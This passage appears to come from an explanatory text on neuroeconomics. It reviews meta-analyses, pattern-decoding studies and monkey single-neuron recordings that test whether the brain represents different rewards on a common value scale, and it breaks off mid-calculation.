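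Bartra and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how large a cluster chance alone tends to produce. A computer moved every peak to a random location, kept the number of peaks in each study the same, and rebuilt the map. It then looked for clusters of neighbouring voxels above a cut-off, added up the shares within each cluster, and recorded the largest total. The researchers repeated this 5,000 times and called a real cluster significant if no more than 5 per cent of the rounds produced one at least as large. Peaks are more common in grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies of neurons, so the computer could move a peak only to places with a similar probability of being grey matter. Otherwise, clusters in grey matter would have looked more surprising than they are.

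The resulting map records where studies reported an effect but not how large the effect was. Suppose a hundred laboratories scanned people like Anna with the overlap-only brain, in which activity rises by 0.5 per euro of value for money and by 0.2 for snacks. Every laboratory with enough data would report a peak for money and a peak for snacks in the vmPFC. The maps for money and snacks would match, and they wouldn't show that the same value produces more activity for money than for snacks. A meta-analysis of peaks can therefore support overlap, but it can't test a common scale. It can't test a shared code either, because the original BOLD analyses don't show which cells were active.

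Overlap is also looser here than in a single experiment, because two studies with peaks 18 millimetres apart both count towards the voxel halfway between them.

These limits apply to the meta-analysis of thirteen studies in Levy and Glimcher's 2012 review, *The root of all value*. Its highlights present part of the vmPFC as the main area that represents value on a common scale. Thirteen sets of coordinates can show that studies of different rewards report value signals in the same part of the vmPFC, but the claim about a common scale needs other evidence, such as Levy and Glimcher's own experiment with food and money. According to Bartra and colleagues, the review's analysis also covered only the vmPFC and neighbouring regions, so it couldn't show whether value signals overlap as much in the ventral striatum.

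### What 206 studies report

Bartra and colleagues started mainly from the 1,121 papers that a medical database returned for "fMRI" and "reward" in November 2011. They kept a result only if there was separate evidence that participants preferred one outcome to another, such as choices, ratings, or the fact that more money is better than less. They dropped one finding about attractive faces because the original researchers had inferred how rewarding the faces were from activity in the striatum, so including it would have been circular. They also left out physical pain and drugs, which have large literatures of their own.

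Another rule excluded analyses that searched only a region chosen in advance. A researcher who looks for value only in the vmPFC can't find it anywhere else, and enough such studies would create a vmPFC cluster by themselves. The final pool covered 3,857 participants. The median study had 17, and the smallest had 6.

In 200 of the papers, activity somewhere in the brain rose with subjective value. Of these studies, 42 per cent reported a peak within 10 millimetres of the point in the striatum where the most studies agreed. The equivalent figure was 23.5 per cent for the vmPFC and 16 per cent for the anterior insula, which ranked next.

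These shares are low for areas that are supposed to track the value of everything. One reason is that the peaks are scattered. Of the 200 studies, 112 reported a peak somewhere in the vmPFC, but Bartra and colleagues drew the region's boundaries widely, giving it about fourteen times the volume of one sphere. Another reason is that small studies miss real effects. Even if everyone had a value signal at exactly the same spot, the share there would be only 25 per cent if a typical study had one chance in four of detecting it. So the shares don't measure how many people have the signal, and a low share is only weak evidence that an area lacks one.

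The highest shares varied with the stage of the decision and the kind of reward:

| Studies in which activity rose with value | Number of studies | Highest share in vmPFC | Highest share in striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 23.5% | 42.0% |
| Any reward, while deciding | 27 | 48.1% | 37.0% |
| Any reward, on receipt | 140 | 24.3% | 37.9% |
| Money, on receipt | 82 | 26.8% | 46.3% |
| Primary rewards, on receipt | 33 | 36.4% | 30.3% |

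Studies of decision value were more likely than studies of outcome value to report a peak somewhere in the vmPFC (22 of 27, against 72 of 140). The two groups did not differ significantly in the striatum. The vmPFC result fits the common-currency hypothesis fairly well, since the hypothesis is about how people choose, but the 27 decision-value studies are a small part of the pool.

Primary rewards are things that people enjoy directly, such as juice, smells and music. Bartra and colleagues compared them with money only at the moment of receipt, when they expected the two to differ most. Both kinds of reward produced overlapping clusters in the striatum and the vmPFC. Within parts of the striatum, peaks were denser for money than for primary rewards. Bartra and colleagues suggest that participants valued the money more than a small amount of juice. If so, the pooled studies didn't match the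 rewards for value, which a test of a common scale would require.

The comparison leaves out decision value, so it doesn't show whether the signals for money and primary rewards also overlap while people are choosing. The result also covers only money and a mixture of sensory pleasures, so we can't extend it to social rewards such as praise or a good reputation. Bartra and colleagues counted attractive faces as primary rewards but excluded signals of social approval, along with humour, artwork and pictures of food, because these were neither money nor clearly primary.

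Bartra and colleagues then looked for voxels that passed five tests. Peaks where activity rose with value had to be denser there than peaks where it fell, and the voxel had to lie in a significant cluster for each of decisions, receipt, money and primary rewards. One area in the ventral striatum and one in the vmPFC passed all five. Their volumes were 4.0 and 3.6 cubic centimetres, each slightly smaller than a sphere with a 10-millimetre radius. Bartra and colleagues propose that these two areas form the core of a "valuation system".

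This is strong evidence that the two areas often respond to value, and that the response isn't limited to money or to one stage of a decision. But the evidence for each test could come from different studies, so the result doesn't show that any one person has a brain area with all five properties.

### The striatum's response to penalties

Penalties help to separate value from salience, because only a salience signal should rise as losses grow. Of the 37 studies in the pool that reported results for penalties, 32 found greater activity somewhere in the brain for larger ones. The peaks from these 32 studies clustered in the anterior insula and the striatum, and 31 per cent of the studies had a peak near the same spot in the right striatum. Parts of both regions also responded more to larger rewards. This suggests a U-shaped response, which is high for large gains and large losses and low for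 small ones.

Much of the striatum's response to penalties seems to come from anticipation. In eleven of the studies, participants saw a cue announcing a possible gain or loss, then had to respond quickly to win the money or avoid losing it. Nine of the eleven reported greater activity for worse prospects near the same point in the right striatum. This activity may reflect arousal or preparation, since people who might lose a large sum have good reason to get ready. Bartra and colleagues found no significant clustering of this kind in the striatum when people received the outcome.

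The results also varied by location within the striatum. In its upper and rear parts, some studies found activity that rose with value and others found activity that fell. Towards the front of the ventral striatum, nearly all found activity that rose. But on average, the peaks for rising activity were only about 5 millimetres further forward and 3 millimetres lower than the peaks for falling activity, well within the radius of one sphere.

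High activity in the striatum could mean that a person expects either a large gain or a large loss, which makes it hard to infer a person's preferences from that activity. Bartra and colleagues conclude that researchers can infer value from striatal activity only if they keep to narrow areas at the front of the ventral striatum.

In the vmPFC, by contrast, peaks for larger penalties didn't cluster significantly. This doesn't show that the vmPFC tracks how bad a loss is. Only 10 studies reported greater activity for smaller penalties anywhere in the brain, and their peaks didn't cluster significantly either. As Bartra and colleagues acknowledge, vmPFC activity may rise with rewards and stay flat for penalties. It would then differ between gains of 5 and 50 euros, but not between losses of 5 and 50 euros. In a gambling experiment by Tom and colleagues, activity in the medial OFC fell as possible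 losses grew, which is evidence against a flat response, but only from one experiment.

### Food towards the back, money towards the front

Clithero and Rangel, in *Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value*, used a stricter rule for including studies. They accepted only analyses that related brain activity to a graded measure of value, not those that compared high value with low. This left 104 analyses from 81 studies.

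They also replaced the sphere around each peak with a cloud of probability that thins out with distance, because the reported position of a peak is never exact. If pᵢ is the probability that analysis i has a true peak in a given voxel, the voxel's score is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The score at each location is the probability that at least one analysis has a true peak there. If two analyses each have a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.0396. Like the share that Bartra and colleagues computed, the score is based on location and does not measure the size of a response.

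Across all the studies, Clithero and Rangel found reliable value signals in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex. They then divided the analyses into 50 of money, 24 of food and 24 of other rewards, such as faces and donations to charity. Only part of the vmPFC was significant in all three groups. The ventral striatum was significant for money and other rewards, but not for food.

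The small number of food studies doesn't fully explain this, because the mixed group was just as small and its strongest cluster was in the ventral striatum. Bartra and colleagues found a cluster there for primary rewards, but their category combined juice with music and faces, so the food studies may have contributed little to it. Clithero and Rangel leave the question open, but they doubt that food generally fails to activate the ventral striatum, since several individual experiments with food have found value signals there.

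Some ventral striatum activity may also reflect prediction error instead of value. Someone who expects nothing and receives a reward worth 5 has an outcome value and a prediction error of 5, so the two are hard to separate unless an experiment varies expectations. Clithero and Rangel excluded results that researchers had explicitly linked to prediction errors, but they warn that the two signals are highly correlated in many of the studies they kept. The few experiments that separated the two signals found value in the vmPFC and prediction error in the ventral striatum. If that pattern holds generally, the ventral striatum helps people learn values but may not represent the values they compare when they choose.

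Within the vmPFC, the location of the peaks depended on the reward. The strongest peak for food was 28 millimetres in front of the standard landmark, and the strongest peak for money was at 40. In a direct comparison, food was more likely to produce a peak at around 27 millimetres and money at around 60. Clithero and Rangel interpret this as a gradient from concrete rewards at the back to abstract ones at the front. The pattern isn't neat, since money also had a peak at 32 millimetres, and the peaks for the mixed group ranged from 38 to 62.

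Timing could have produced a false gradient. Food studies often measure the brain's response while people taste the food, whereas money studies more often measure it while people decide. Clithero and Rangel checked this by dividing the food studies into 12 analyses of decisions and 12 of receipt. Both sets showed activity in the rear part of the vmPFC, which suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation. But with so few analyses, they had to use a more lenient statistical threshold.

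Bartra and colleagues found no such gradient. They tested whether the coordinates of a peak in the vmPFC could predict if it came from a study of money or of primary rewards, and the predictions were no better than chance. The two results may be compatible, because primary rewards are a much broader category than food and this test covered only the receipt of rewards. Still, the null result is a reason to treat the gradient as tentative.

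If the gradient is real, it fits Levy and Glimcher's proposal that partly separate networks for different rewards converge on a shared one. The exchange rate a researcher computes could then depend on where they measure. If the responses themselves follow the same gradient, a reading from the back of the vmPFC would overstate the value of food relative to money, and a reading from the front would understate it. A common scale would be plausible only in the area between them.

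### Whole maps instead of peaks

A study of 17 people may contain a real value signal that is too weak to pass the statistical threshold. Its list of peaks won't mention the signal, so a meta-analysis of peaks treats the area as if nothing had happened there. Researchers can avoid this loss if they have the original statistical maps. For every voxel, a map gives a z-score, which expresses how far the result departs from what chance would produce. A simple way to combine N maps is

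Z = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N) ÷ √N.

If 21 maps each have a z-score of 1 at the same voxel, none of them is significant there by itself. But dividing the sum of their z-scores, 21, by the square root of 21 gives a combined z-score of about 4.6, which is far above the usual threshold.

Clithero and Rangel analyzed 21 brain maps of decision value from 16 studies, all from Rangel's research. They based their main results on a random-effects method, which allows effects to vary between studies. The strongest result was in the vmPFC, with a z-score of 6.88. The ventral striatum was less prominent than in the analysis of activation peaks.

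This analysis is a useful check on the loss of weak signals, but it isn't an independent replication. The studies came from one laboratory, so they probably used similar equipment, tasks and analysis methods. Some participants were also counted more than once. For example, the experiment by Chib and colleagues with snacks, trinkets and money supplied three maps from the same nineteen people. Eleven of the 21 maps involved food or juice and only three involved money, so the pool was poorly suited to comparing rewards.

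Whole maps don't solve the problem of scale either, because a z-score depends on the number of participants and the noise in the data as well as on the size of the response. Money could have a higher z-score than food because the money study was larger, or because the food study had more head movement. To test for a common scale, a meta-analysis would need the change in activity per unit of value for each reward, with all the values in the same unit. Clithero and Rangel couldn't assess experiments in which people compared different kinds of reward, because there were too few.

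Value signals overlap with the default mode network, a group of brain regions that are more active when people rest than when they do a demanding task. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 experiments on value or on this network and found considerable overlap in the central vmPFC and the upper part of the posterior cingulate cortex. Value may be one of several things these regions process. But the overlap also strengthens the concern that vmPFC activity partly tracks how easy a choice is, since an easy choice is closer to rest. Many of the original experiments share this confound, so pooling more coordinates can't remove it.

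### Studies that use bids

"Subjective value" covers many measures in these meta-analyses, including prices, pleasantness ratings and points won in a game. To avoid this mixture, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, included only studies in which participants bid in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. They preregistered their plan and found 24 studies, with 731 participants.

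Activity in the vmPFC rose reliably with people's bids, and 17 of the 24 studies contributed to this cluster. The ventral striatum also had clusters on both sides, but only five studies contributed to the left one and four to the right. Two areas of the right frontal lobe and the right anterior insula had clusters too, each based on four to six studies.

Participants bid inside the scanner in 16 of the studies. In the other eight, they bid outside it and did something else during the scan, such as looking at the items. Newton-Fenner and colleagues expected the same regions in both groups, because they thought the brain values things automatically. Only the vmPFC and the neighbouring OFC appeared in both. This supports the vmPFC as the most dependable site, but the smaller group had only 196 participants and 32 peaks in total, and Newton-Fenner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions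 from the split.

Bids express every item's value in money, as a test of a common scale requires. But Newton-Fenner and colleagues worked from peak coordinates, which don't show how steeply activity rose with the bids. They also used only the trinkets from the experiment by Chib and colleagues, leaving out the snacks and money that had allowed it to compare categories. Their result is evidence that the vmPFC responds to what people will pay, across a collection of studies weighted towards food.

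The result is also not fully independent of earlier meta-analyses, because seven of its 24 studies were among the 81 that Clithero and Rangel used.

### Social rewards in the pools

These meta-analyses are weak on social rewards. Clithero and Rangel's mixed group combined faces and charitable donations with nonsocial rewards, so its overlap with food and money can't show whether the social rewards alone would have produced the same result.

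Gu, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared social and monetary rewards more directly in *Love is analogous to money in human brain*. They pooled 21 analyses of people anticipating social rewards and 94 of people anticipating money. Both kinds of anticipation engaged the ventral striatum, the anterior insula, a dopamine-producing area of the midbrain and an area of the frontal cortex that helps prepare movements. They present this overlap as support for a common neural currency.

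The vmPFC was not part of this shared circuit, although it is the strongest candidate for a common scale for food and money. The circuit did include some areas where Bartra and colleagues found greater activity for larger penalties. People waiting to earn a smile or a coin are alert and ready to respond, so common activity in these areas may reflect preparation as much as value. The comparison also concerns anticipation, so the overlap doesn't show that people use the same signal to choose between money and approval.

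### Small samples, missing results and choices in the analysis

Small studies miss many real effects and locate the ones they find less precisely. Both problems make a meta-analysis less likely to detect a difference between rewards. Bartra and colleagues report no significant difference between money and primary rewards in the vmPFC. This makes a large difference in location less likely, but they could easily have missed a difference of a few millimetres.

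In most fields, unpublished null results inflate the average effect. Bartra and colleagues argue that they do less harm to a meta-analysis of brain locations, because leaving out studies that found nothing doesn't obviously shift the remaining peaks towards one place. Newton-Fenner and colleagues tested whether missing studies could change their results by adding invented studies with no real effect to their analysis. They estimated that about seven studies might have gone unpublished, and all their clusters except the one in the insula remained when at least that many invented studies were added.

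This test accounts for studies with no consistent result, but not for a preference for results in well-known brain regions. When most of these studies appeared, researchers already expected to see value signals in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. If researchers tried several analyses and kept the one with a peak where theory predicted it, the published coordinates would cluster there too. Excluding analyses that searched only chosen regions reduces the problem, and Newton-Fenner and colleagues removed 22 papers for this reason, but meta-analysts still can't tell which whole-brain analyses a researcher tried and abandoned.

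Bartra and colleagues also compared their map with one from an automated database, based on coordinates from 203 papers that often used the word "reward". The maps looked very similar, even though only 44 of these papers were in their own pool. So the result doesn't depend much on which papers they selected, but both sets came from a field where researchers shared the same expectations.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of analytic choices. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people, who had accepted or refused gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, six of them about value signals in the vmPFC or the ventral striatum, but no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

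About 84 per cent of the teams reported that vmPFC activity fell as possible losses grew in one of two groups of participants. For the other five hypotheses about the vmPFC and ventral striatum, between 21 and 37 per cent of teams reported a significant effect. Researchers who traded on the outcome in a prediction market overestimated how many results would be significant, even when they had worked on the data themselves.

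The teams often disagreed about significance even when their statistical maps were very similar before the final steps of analysis. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' results, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. These results favour pooling whole maps over peaks, since a list of peaks contains only what survived those final steps. A laboratory that reports no peak in the ventral striatum may have nearly the same map as one that does.

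The combined result shows that the value signals in this dataset didn't depend on one team's analysis choices. All 70 teams analysed the same 108 people, so their results aren't independent replications. The participants gambled only for money, so the agreement concerns where the brain responds to monetary gains and losses, not whether it responds to other rewards on the same scale.

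## Decoding value across categories from patterns of activity

Pattern decoding uses the differences between neighbouring voxels, which blurring and averaging remove. A researcher trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on scans of a volunteer looking at snacks. Each scan is labelled by whether the volunteer valued the snack highly. The researcher then tests the classifier on scans of the same volunteer looking at sums of money. Guessing would sort half of these correctly. A reliably higher score means that wanting money and wanting food change the pattern of activity in similar ways.

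Suppose that a favourite snack, compared with one Anna hardly wants, adds 3 units of activity in the left of two voxels and 1 in the right. A large sum of money, compared with a small one, adds 1 in the left and 3 in the right. The average rise is 2 in both cases, so a blurred map would show perfect overlap. But a classifier that has learned from the snacks to associate higher value with more activity on the left than on the right will rank the small sum above the large one.

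A classifier that only adds up the activity of the two voxels would sort the money correctly, even though the patterns for food and money differ. Successful transfer is therefore better evidence of a shared code if the researcher has first removed the average response. Even then, separate cells for food and money could produce matching voxel patterns if they were mixed in the same proportions in every voxel, and only recordings from single neurons can rule that out.

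Decoding supports a common value code only if a classifier trained on one category can predict value in another. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* reports that vmPFC patterns predicted the value of options in both a food task and a social task. Separate classifiers trained on each task could do this even if the brain used unrelated codes for food and social rewards.

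### Transfer between snacks, goods and money

McNamee and colleagues designed their 2013 experiment for this test. They scanned fifteen people but excluded two because scanner faults had spoiled their data. Participants bid between 0 and 4 euros for an 80 per cent chance of getting each of 120 items, which were snacks, sums of money, and consumer goods such as books and DVDs. The uncertainty gave participants a reason to think about what the money was worth, which they would not need to do for a guaranteed 3 euros.

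The researchers labelled an item "high" or "low" by comparing the participant's bid for it with that participant's median bid for the category. They also subtracted the part of each voxel's signal that an ordinary value analysis could explain, so that the classifier couldn't use it. They then examined small clusters of voxels one at a time, training the classifier on three scanning sessions and testing it on the fourth.

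In part of the medial prefrontal cortex, just above the OFC, the classifier trained on one category worked on another in all six directions (food to money, money to food, and so on). Accuracy across participants was reliably above 50 per cent each time. The effect was modest (t = 2.40 for the weakest direction at the best location), but unlike the earlier overlap, it is evidence of a shared code.

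Decoding did not transfer between categories lower down, in the medial OFC. Patterns towards the back predicted only the value of food, and patterns further forward predicted only the value of consumer goods. The food code grew weaker towards the front while the code for goods grew stronger, which resembles the gradient that Clithero and Rangel found across studies. McNamee and colleagues found no area with a code only for money. They suggest that money may not need a separate code because people value it for what it can be exchanged for. A simpler explanation is that the screen displayed the amount, so participants had little to compute.

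Because the study had only thirteen participants, a decoder's failure to transfer between categories could mean that the shared code was too weak to detect. The opposite gradients for food and goods are harder to explain this way. McNamee and colleagues also found the same arrangement when they reanalysed the scans from Chib and colleagues' experiment.

That reanalysis also helps with a problem in the new experiment. Participants pressed a button to bid 1 euro or more but did nothing to bid zero, and 29 per cent of bids for food were zero. The classifier might therefore have learned to recognise preparation for a button press. When McNamee and colleagues left out the zero bids, the shared code was detectable only at a threshold that didn't correct for the number of brain locations tested, and its peak moved by about 17 millimetres. In the older experiment, people pressed a button on every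 trial, and a classifier trained on one category could still predict value in another.

*Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories* (Gross, Woelbert and colleagues, 2014) compared snacks with activities such as playing sports, daydreaming or going out for drinks. Participants imagined how much pleasure each would give them. Classifiers trained on prefrontal patterns for snacks reliably predicted preferences among activities, and vice versa. A daydream has no taste or packaging, so the classifiers probably weren't relying on sensory features that the two categories shared. But people may form more vivid mental images of things they like, and a classifier could detect that vividness too.

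### Transfer between seeing and hearing

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, kept the reward the same and changed how people learned about it. In the scanner, 26 people chose between a certain 10 shekels and a lottery, such as a 45 per cent chance of 50 shekels. They read some of the lotteries and heard others. The researchers trained a classifier on lotteries presented one way, then tested it on pairs of one high-value and one low-value lottery presented the other way.

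Accuracy in the vmPFC averaged 59 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The average covers only the voxels where each person's result was significant, so it overstates accuracy in a typical part of the region. The most consistent cluster, near the front of the vmPFC, was significant in 85 per cent of participants.

All the rewards were money, so this is evidence that the value code is independent of the senses, not that it is the same for different kinds of reward. Activity in the auditory cortex rose only with the value of heard lotteries, and activity in the higher visual areas only with the value of seen lotteries. This suggests that the vmPFC result isn't just a by-product of sights and sounds. However, unlike McNamee and colleagues, Shuster and Levy did not subtract the average response to value. Their classifier could have succeeded because activity in the whole patch rose with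 value, in which case the decoding result adds little to their separate finding of overlap.

The classifier also wasn't much better in the vmPFC than elsewhere. A search of the whole brain found eight areas where its accuracy was about 59 per cent, including the amygdala, the anterior insula and the cerebellum. Some of these areas respond to anything important or exciting, so the classifier may have detected something other than value.

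### Value or salience

The three experiments used only rewards, and better rewards are usually more exciting. On a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), with 5 as neutral, one can measure salience as the squared distance from neutral. Ratings of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have saliences of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The correlation between these ratings and their saliences is 0.96, so a classifier trained to recognise high value would also recognise high salience. Over the full range from 1 to 9, the correlation is zero, because very bad things are as salient as very good ones.

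A researcher could separate value from salience by training a classifier on gains and testing it on losses. Suppose the classifier has learned to tell a gain of 50 euros from a gain of 5. If it learned value, it should label a loss of 5 euros "high" and a loss of 50 "low". If it learned salience, it should do the opposite, and its accuracy at decoding value should be below 50 per cent.

The review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes a simpler separation of value from salience by Litt and colleagues, who showed people foods ranging from highly disliked to highly liked. Activity in the medial OFC followed value. The insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex responded strongly to both extremes, and the ventral striatum showed a mixture of value and salience. But the experiment used only food, so it couldn't show whether the separation holds for other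 rewards.

Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*, raised the salience objection to the earlier decoding studies and ran an experiment with four kinds of outcome. Participants saw a coloured shape that signalled a possible monetary gain, monetary loss, pleasant face or electric shock to the ankle, and which of four levels to expect. Money ranged from $1 to $100, and the strongest shock was the most a participant had agreed to tolerate. The outcome followed on about a third of trials. The main analysis included 18 of the 29 recruits; most of the others were excluded because they moved their heads too much.

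Participants rated how pleasant they felt on seeing each shape. Instead of training a classifier, Zhang and colleagues separated value from salience by regression. In outline, they fitted

BOLD = b₀ + b₁ × rating + b₂ × (rating − 5)² + noise.

Ratings of 2 and 8 give the same squared term, so only b₁ can account for a difference between them. The researchers took the boundaries of the vmPFC and ventral striatum from the meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues. Average activity in the vmPFC rose with value (p = 0.022) but was not significantly related to salience (p = 0.29). Activity in the ventral striatum varied with both, which fits its response to penalties in the meta-analysis. Activity in the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex varied with salience.

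This is good evidence that average activity in the vmPFC doesn't just measure excitement. But it doesn't fully answer the objection to the decoding studies, because nobody applied those studies' classifiers to the losses and shocks. The part of the cingulate that tracked salience was also close to where McNamee and colleagues found their shared code. The centre of one was about 16 millimetres from the peak of the other, although the two papers used slightly different standard brains. The shared code could therefore still partly encode salience.

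### Value and category in the same place

Zhang and colleagues also looked at patterns, in the 17 people who had seen all sixteen shapes (four kinds of outcome at four levels). For every pair of shapes, they measured how different the patterns of activity were:

difference = 1 − r,

where r is the correlation between the two patterns across neighbouring voxels. They then compared these differences with predictions. If a region encodes only the kind of outcome, the patterns for two levels of shock should be alike, and the patterns for a shock and a face should differ. If it encodes only value, the difference should grow with the gap between the ratings.

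The patterns in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum fitted the category prediction, while those that fitted the value prediction were in parietal and visual areas and higher up in the medial frontal cortex. This is compatible with the finding that vmPFC activity follows value, because a rise in activity that all voxels share has little effect on the correlation r.

To see how the two signals could coexist, the researchers broke vmPFC activity down into components. The largest was close to the average across voxels and followed value but not salience or category. A smaller component, in which some voxels rose as others fell, followed both value and category. The cleanest value signal in the vmPFC was therefore the average response, which McNamee and colleagues had subtracted before training their classifiers.

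Other experiments also found information about category in the vmPFC. Clithero (2011) used patterns there to distinguish images of money from images of faces. *Common and Unique Representations in pFC for Place Attractiveness* reports overlapping signals for the attractiveness of faces and places, along with a smaller area of the vmPFC where the patterns for the two differed. These results count against a version of the hypothesis in which the vmPFC represents only value, but they are compatible with a shared code because one group of voxels can carry information about both value and category.

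### The same order in different units

Even perfect transfer would not establish a common scale. Many classifiers reduce a pattern to a single number, a weighted sum of activity across voxels, and label a trial "high" if that number exceeds a cut-off. Here are four invented readings of this kind for Anna:

| Offer | Worth to Anna | Label | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet of crisps | €1 | Low | 0.6 |
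| Box of chocolates | €10 | High | 6.0 |
| 1 euro | €1 | Low | 1.0 |
| 10 euros | €10 | High | 10.0 |

A classifier trained on the snacks might put its cut-off halfway between their readings, at 3.3, and would label both sums of money correctly. One trained on the money would put its cut-off at 5.5 and label both snacks correctly. Accuracy is 100 per cent in both directions, even though the chocolates, which Anna values at 10 euros, produce the same reading as 6 euros would.

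Labelling each category by its own median widens the gap. Someone might bid 2 euros for both a snack and a gamble, but usually bid less for snacks and more for gambles. The snack would then count as "high" and the gamble as "low". On a common scale, both would produce the same reading, so the classifier would get one wrong. It would score better on a brain that represents how good something is for its kind.

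A stricter test would train a program to predict the bid itself. If the brain used a common scale, a program that learned from snacks what reading goes with each euro of value would also predict the actual bids for money. In Anna's case, it would divide the reading by 0.6 and predict a value of about €16.70 for the 10 euros. Its predictions would still correlate perfectly with what the money was worth to her, so the researcher would have to check their size as well as their order.

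Shuster and Levy's experiment with seen and heard lotteries provides partial evidence on this point. Participants had almost identical attitudes to risk in both conditions, so a given lottery was worth about the same to them either way. If the brain uses a common scale, vmPFC activity should rise equally steeply with value in both conditions. Shuster and Levy report 95 per cent ranges for the slope of roughly 0.43 to 0.71 with heard lotteries and 0.25 to 0.56 with seen ones. The slopes could therefore be equal, or the one for heard lotteries could be twice as steep.

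Zhang and colleagues found that the average-like component in the vmPFC didn't differ significantly between kinds of outcome after they adjusted for the ratings. A common scale predicts this result, but the sample was small, and the study measured value with pleasantness ratings, which may not match the trades people would make.

Gross and colleagues make the strongest claim about scale. Their classifiers also predicted preferences from one person to another, and they conclude that the brain represents value on a common scale that is comparable even between people. The argument about Anna's snacks and money applies here too. If another person, Ben, had readings 60 per cent as large as hers for everything, a classifier trained on Anna could still sort his high-value snacks from his low-value ones. This would show that similar patterns accompany wanting something in both people, but not that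 the same reading in both means they want something equally.

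## Recordings from neurons, brain damage and stimulation

Recordings from single neurons can show whether the same cells respond to different rewards, which pattern decoding cannot. Most of these recordings come from monkeys, because the electrodes have to go into the brain. The monkeys choose between drinks rather than bid for snacks, and their choices give an exchange rate, as Anna's do.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

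In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. In one case, the monkey was indifferent between one unit of juice A and 4.1 units of juice B. One unit of A was therefore worth 4.1 units of B, and two units of A were worth 8.2.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad describe a cell whose activity was about the same whether the monkey took one unit of juice A or four units of juice B, which were worth about the same to the monkey. Its activity was different when the monkey took two units of A, worth about twice as much. A cell that tracked the amount of liquid would respond very differently to one unit of A and four units of B. The value of the juice the monkey chose accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the cell's activity.

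This was one of three types of cell. The table shows what an ideal cell of each type would signal at that exchange rate, with values in units of B:

| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for A | Offer value cell for B | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 4.1 | 2 | 4.1 | A |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 4.1 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 A or 6 B | A | 8.2 | 6 | 8.2 | A |

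An offer value cell follows the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey takes it. A chosen value cell follows the value of whatever the monkey takes, and a chosen juice cell signals only which juice the monkey takes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that these variables explained the population's activity better than many others, including total value and the difference in value. The signals also didn't depend on which side an offer appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to choose it, so the cells were not just preparing an eye movement. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reports the same three variables.

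Chosen value cells provide evidence for a shared code and a common scale that brain scans can't. A single cell tracks the value of both juices and responds equally when the monkey values them equally. But a cell can signal the chosen value only after the choice is made, so it may reflect the decision without having contributed to it. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* treats offer value as the input to the decision, and chosen value and chosen juice as its output.

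On that reading, the input comes from different cells for each juice. This is closer to Ruff and Fehr's suggestion of separate, neighbouring neurons for different rewards than to a single pool. The two groups could still share a scale if a unit of value changed firing by the same amount in both. However, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that the firing range of offer value cells didn't depend on whether the monkey preferred the juice they encoded. If the offers of A spanned twice as much value as the offers of B, the same change in firing would represent twice as much value in the cells for A as in the cells for B.

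Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that neurons linked to one juice became linked to a different one when the context changed, although the organisation of the circuit persisted. A cell that follows the value of apple juice may therefore stop following it when other drinks are available.

### Rewards other than juice

The common-currency hypothesis concerns comparisons between rewards that differ more than two juices do. Some recordings extend the juice result. Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa (2014), in *Integration of Multiple Determinants in the Neuronal Computation of Economic Values*, found that the activity of value cells reflected the monkeys' attitudes to risk. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also describe an experiment by Watson and Platt in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters.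 Activity in OFC neurons followed the value implied by that trade-off. This is one of the few single-cell results that compare a social reward with a drink.

Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, report a result that doesn't fit the common-currency hypothesis. Their monkeys gave up water to learn the outcome of a gamble early, even though this only satisfied their curiosity. If a monkey will give up a sip of water for the information, a cell that encodes both on one scale should respond to the information as it does to an extra sip. The monkeys combined the two values when they chose, but their orbitofrontal neurons showed no systematic tendency to do so.

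Blanchard and colleagues recorded in area 13, the part of the OFC where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had found their value cells, so a difference in location doesn't easily explain the conflict. The results may differ because information isn't something a monkey consumes. These monkeys traded one good against another in an orderly way, yet their area 13 neurons did not reliably combine the two values. Either the brain combined them elsewhere, or it did so without any cells that represent the total.

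### Neurons that rise and neurons that fall

Some value cells fire faster as an option improves, and others fire more slowly. Both signals are useful, since a later stage of processing can learn that less firing in a particular cell means a better option. But a brain scanner averages activity across many cells, so these opposite responses can cancel out.

Suppose that a patch of tissue contains 100 value neurons, and that each changes its firing by 2 pulses per second for every euro of value. If 50 rise and 50 fall, the average doesn't change at all, and a scanner would find no value signal in a patch made up entirely of value neurons. If 54 rise and 46 fall, the average change is

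(54 × 2 − 46 × 2) ÷ 100 = 0.16 pulses per second per euro,

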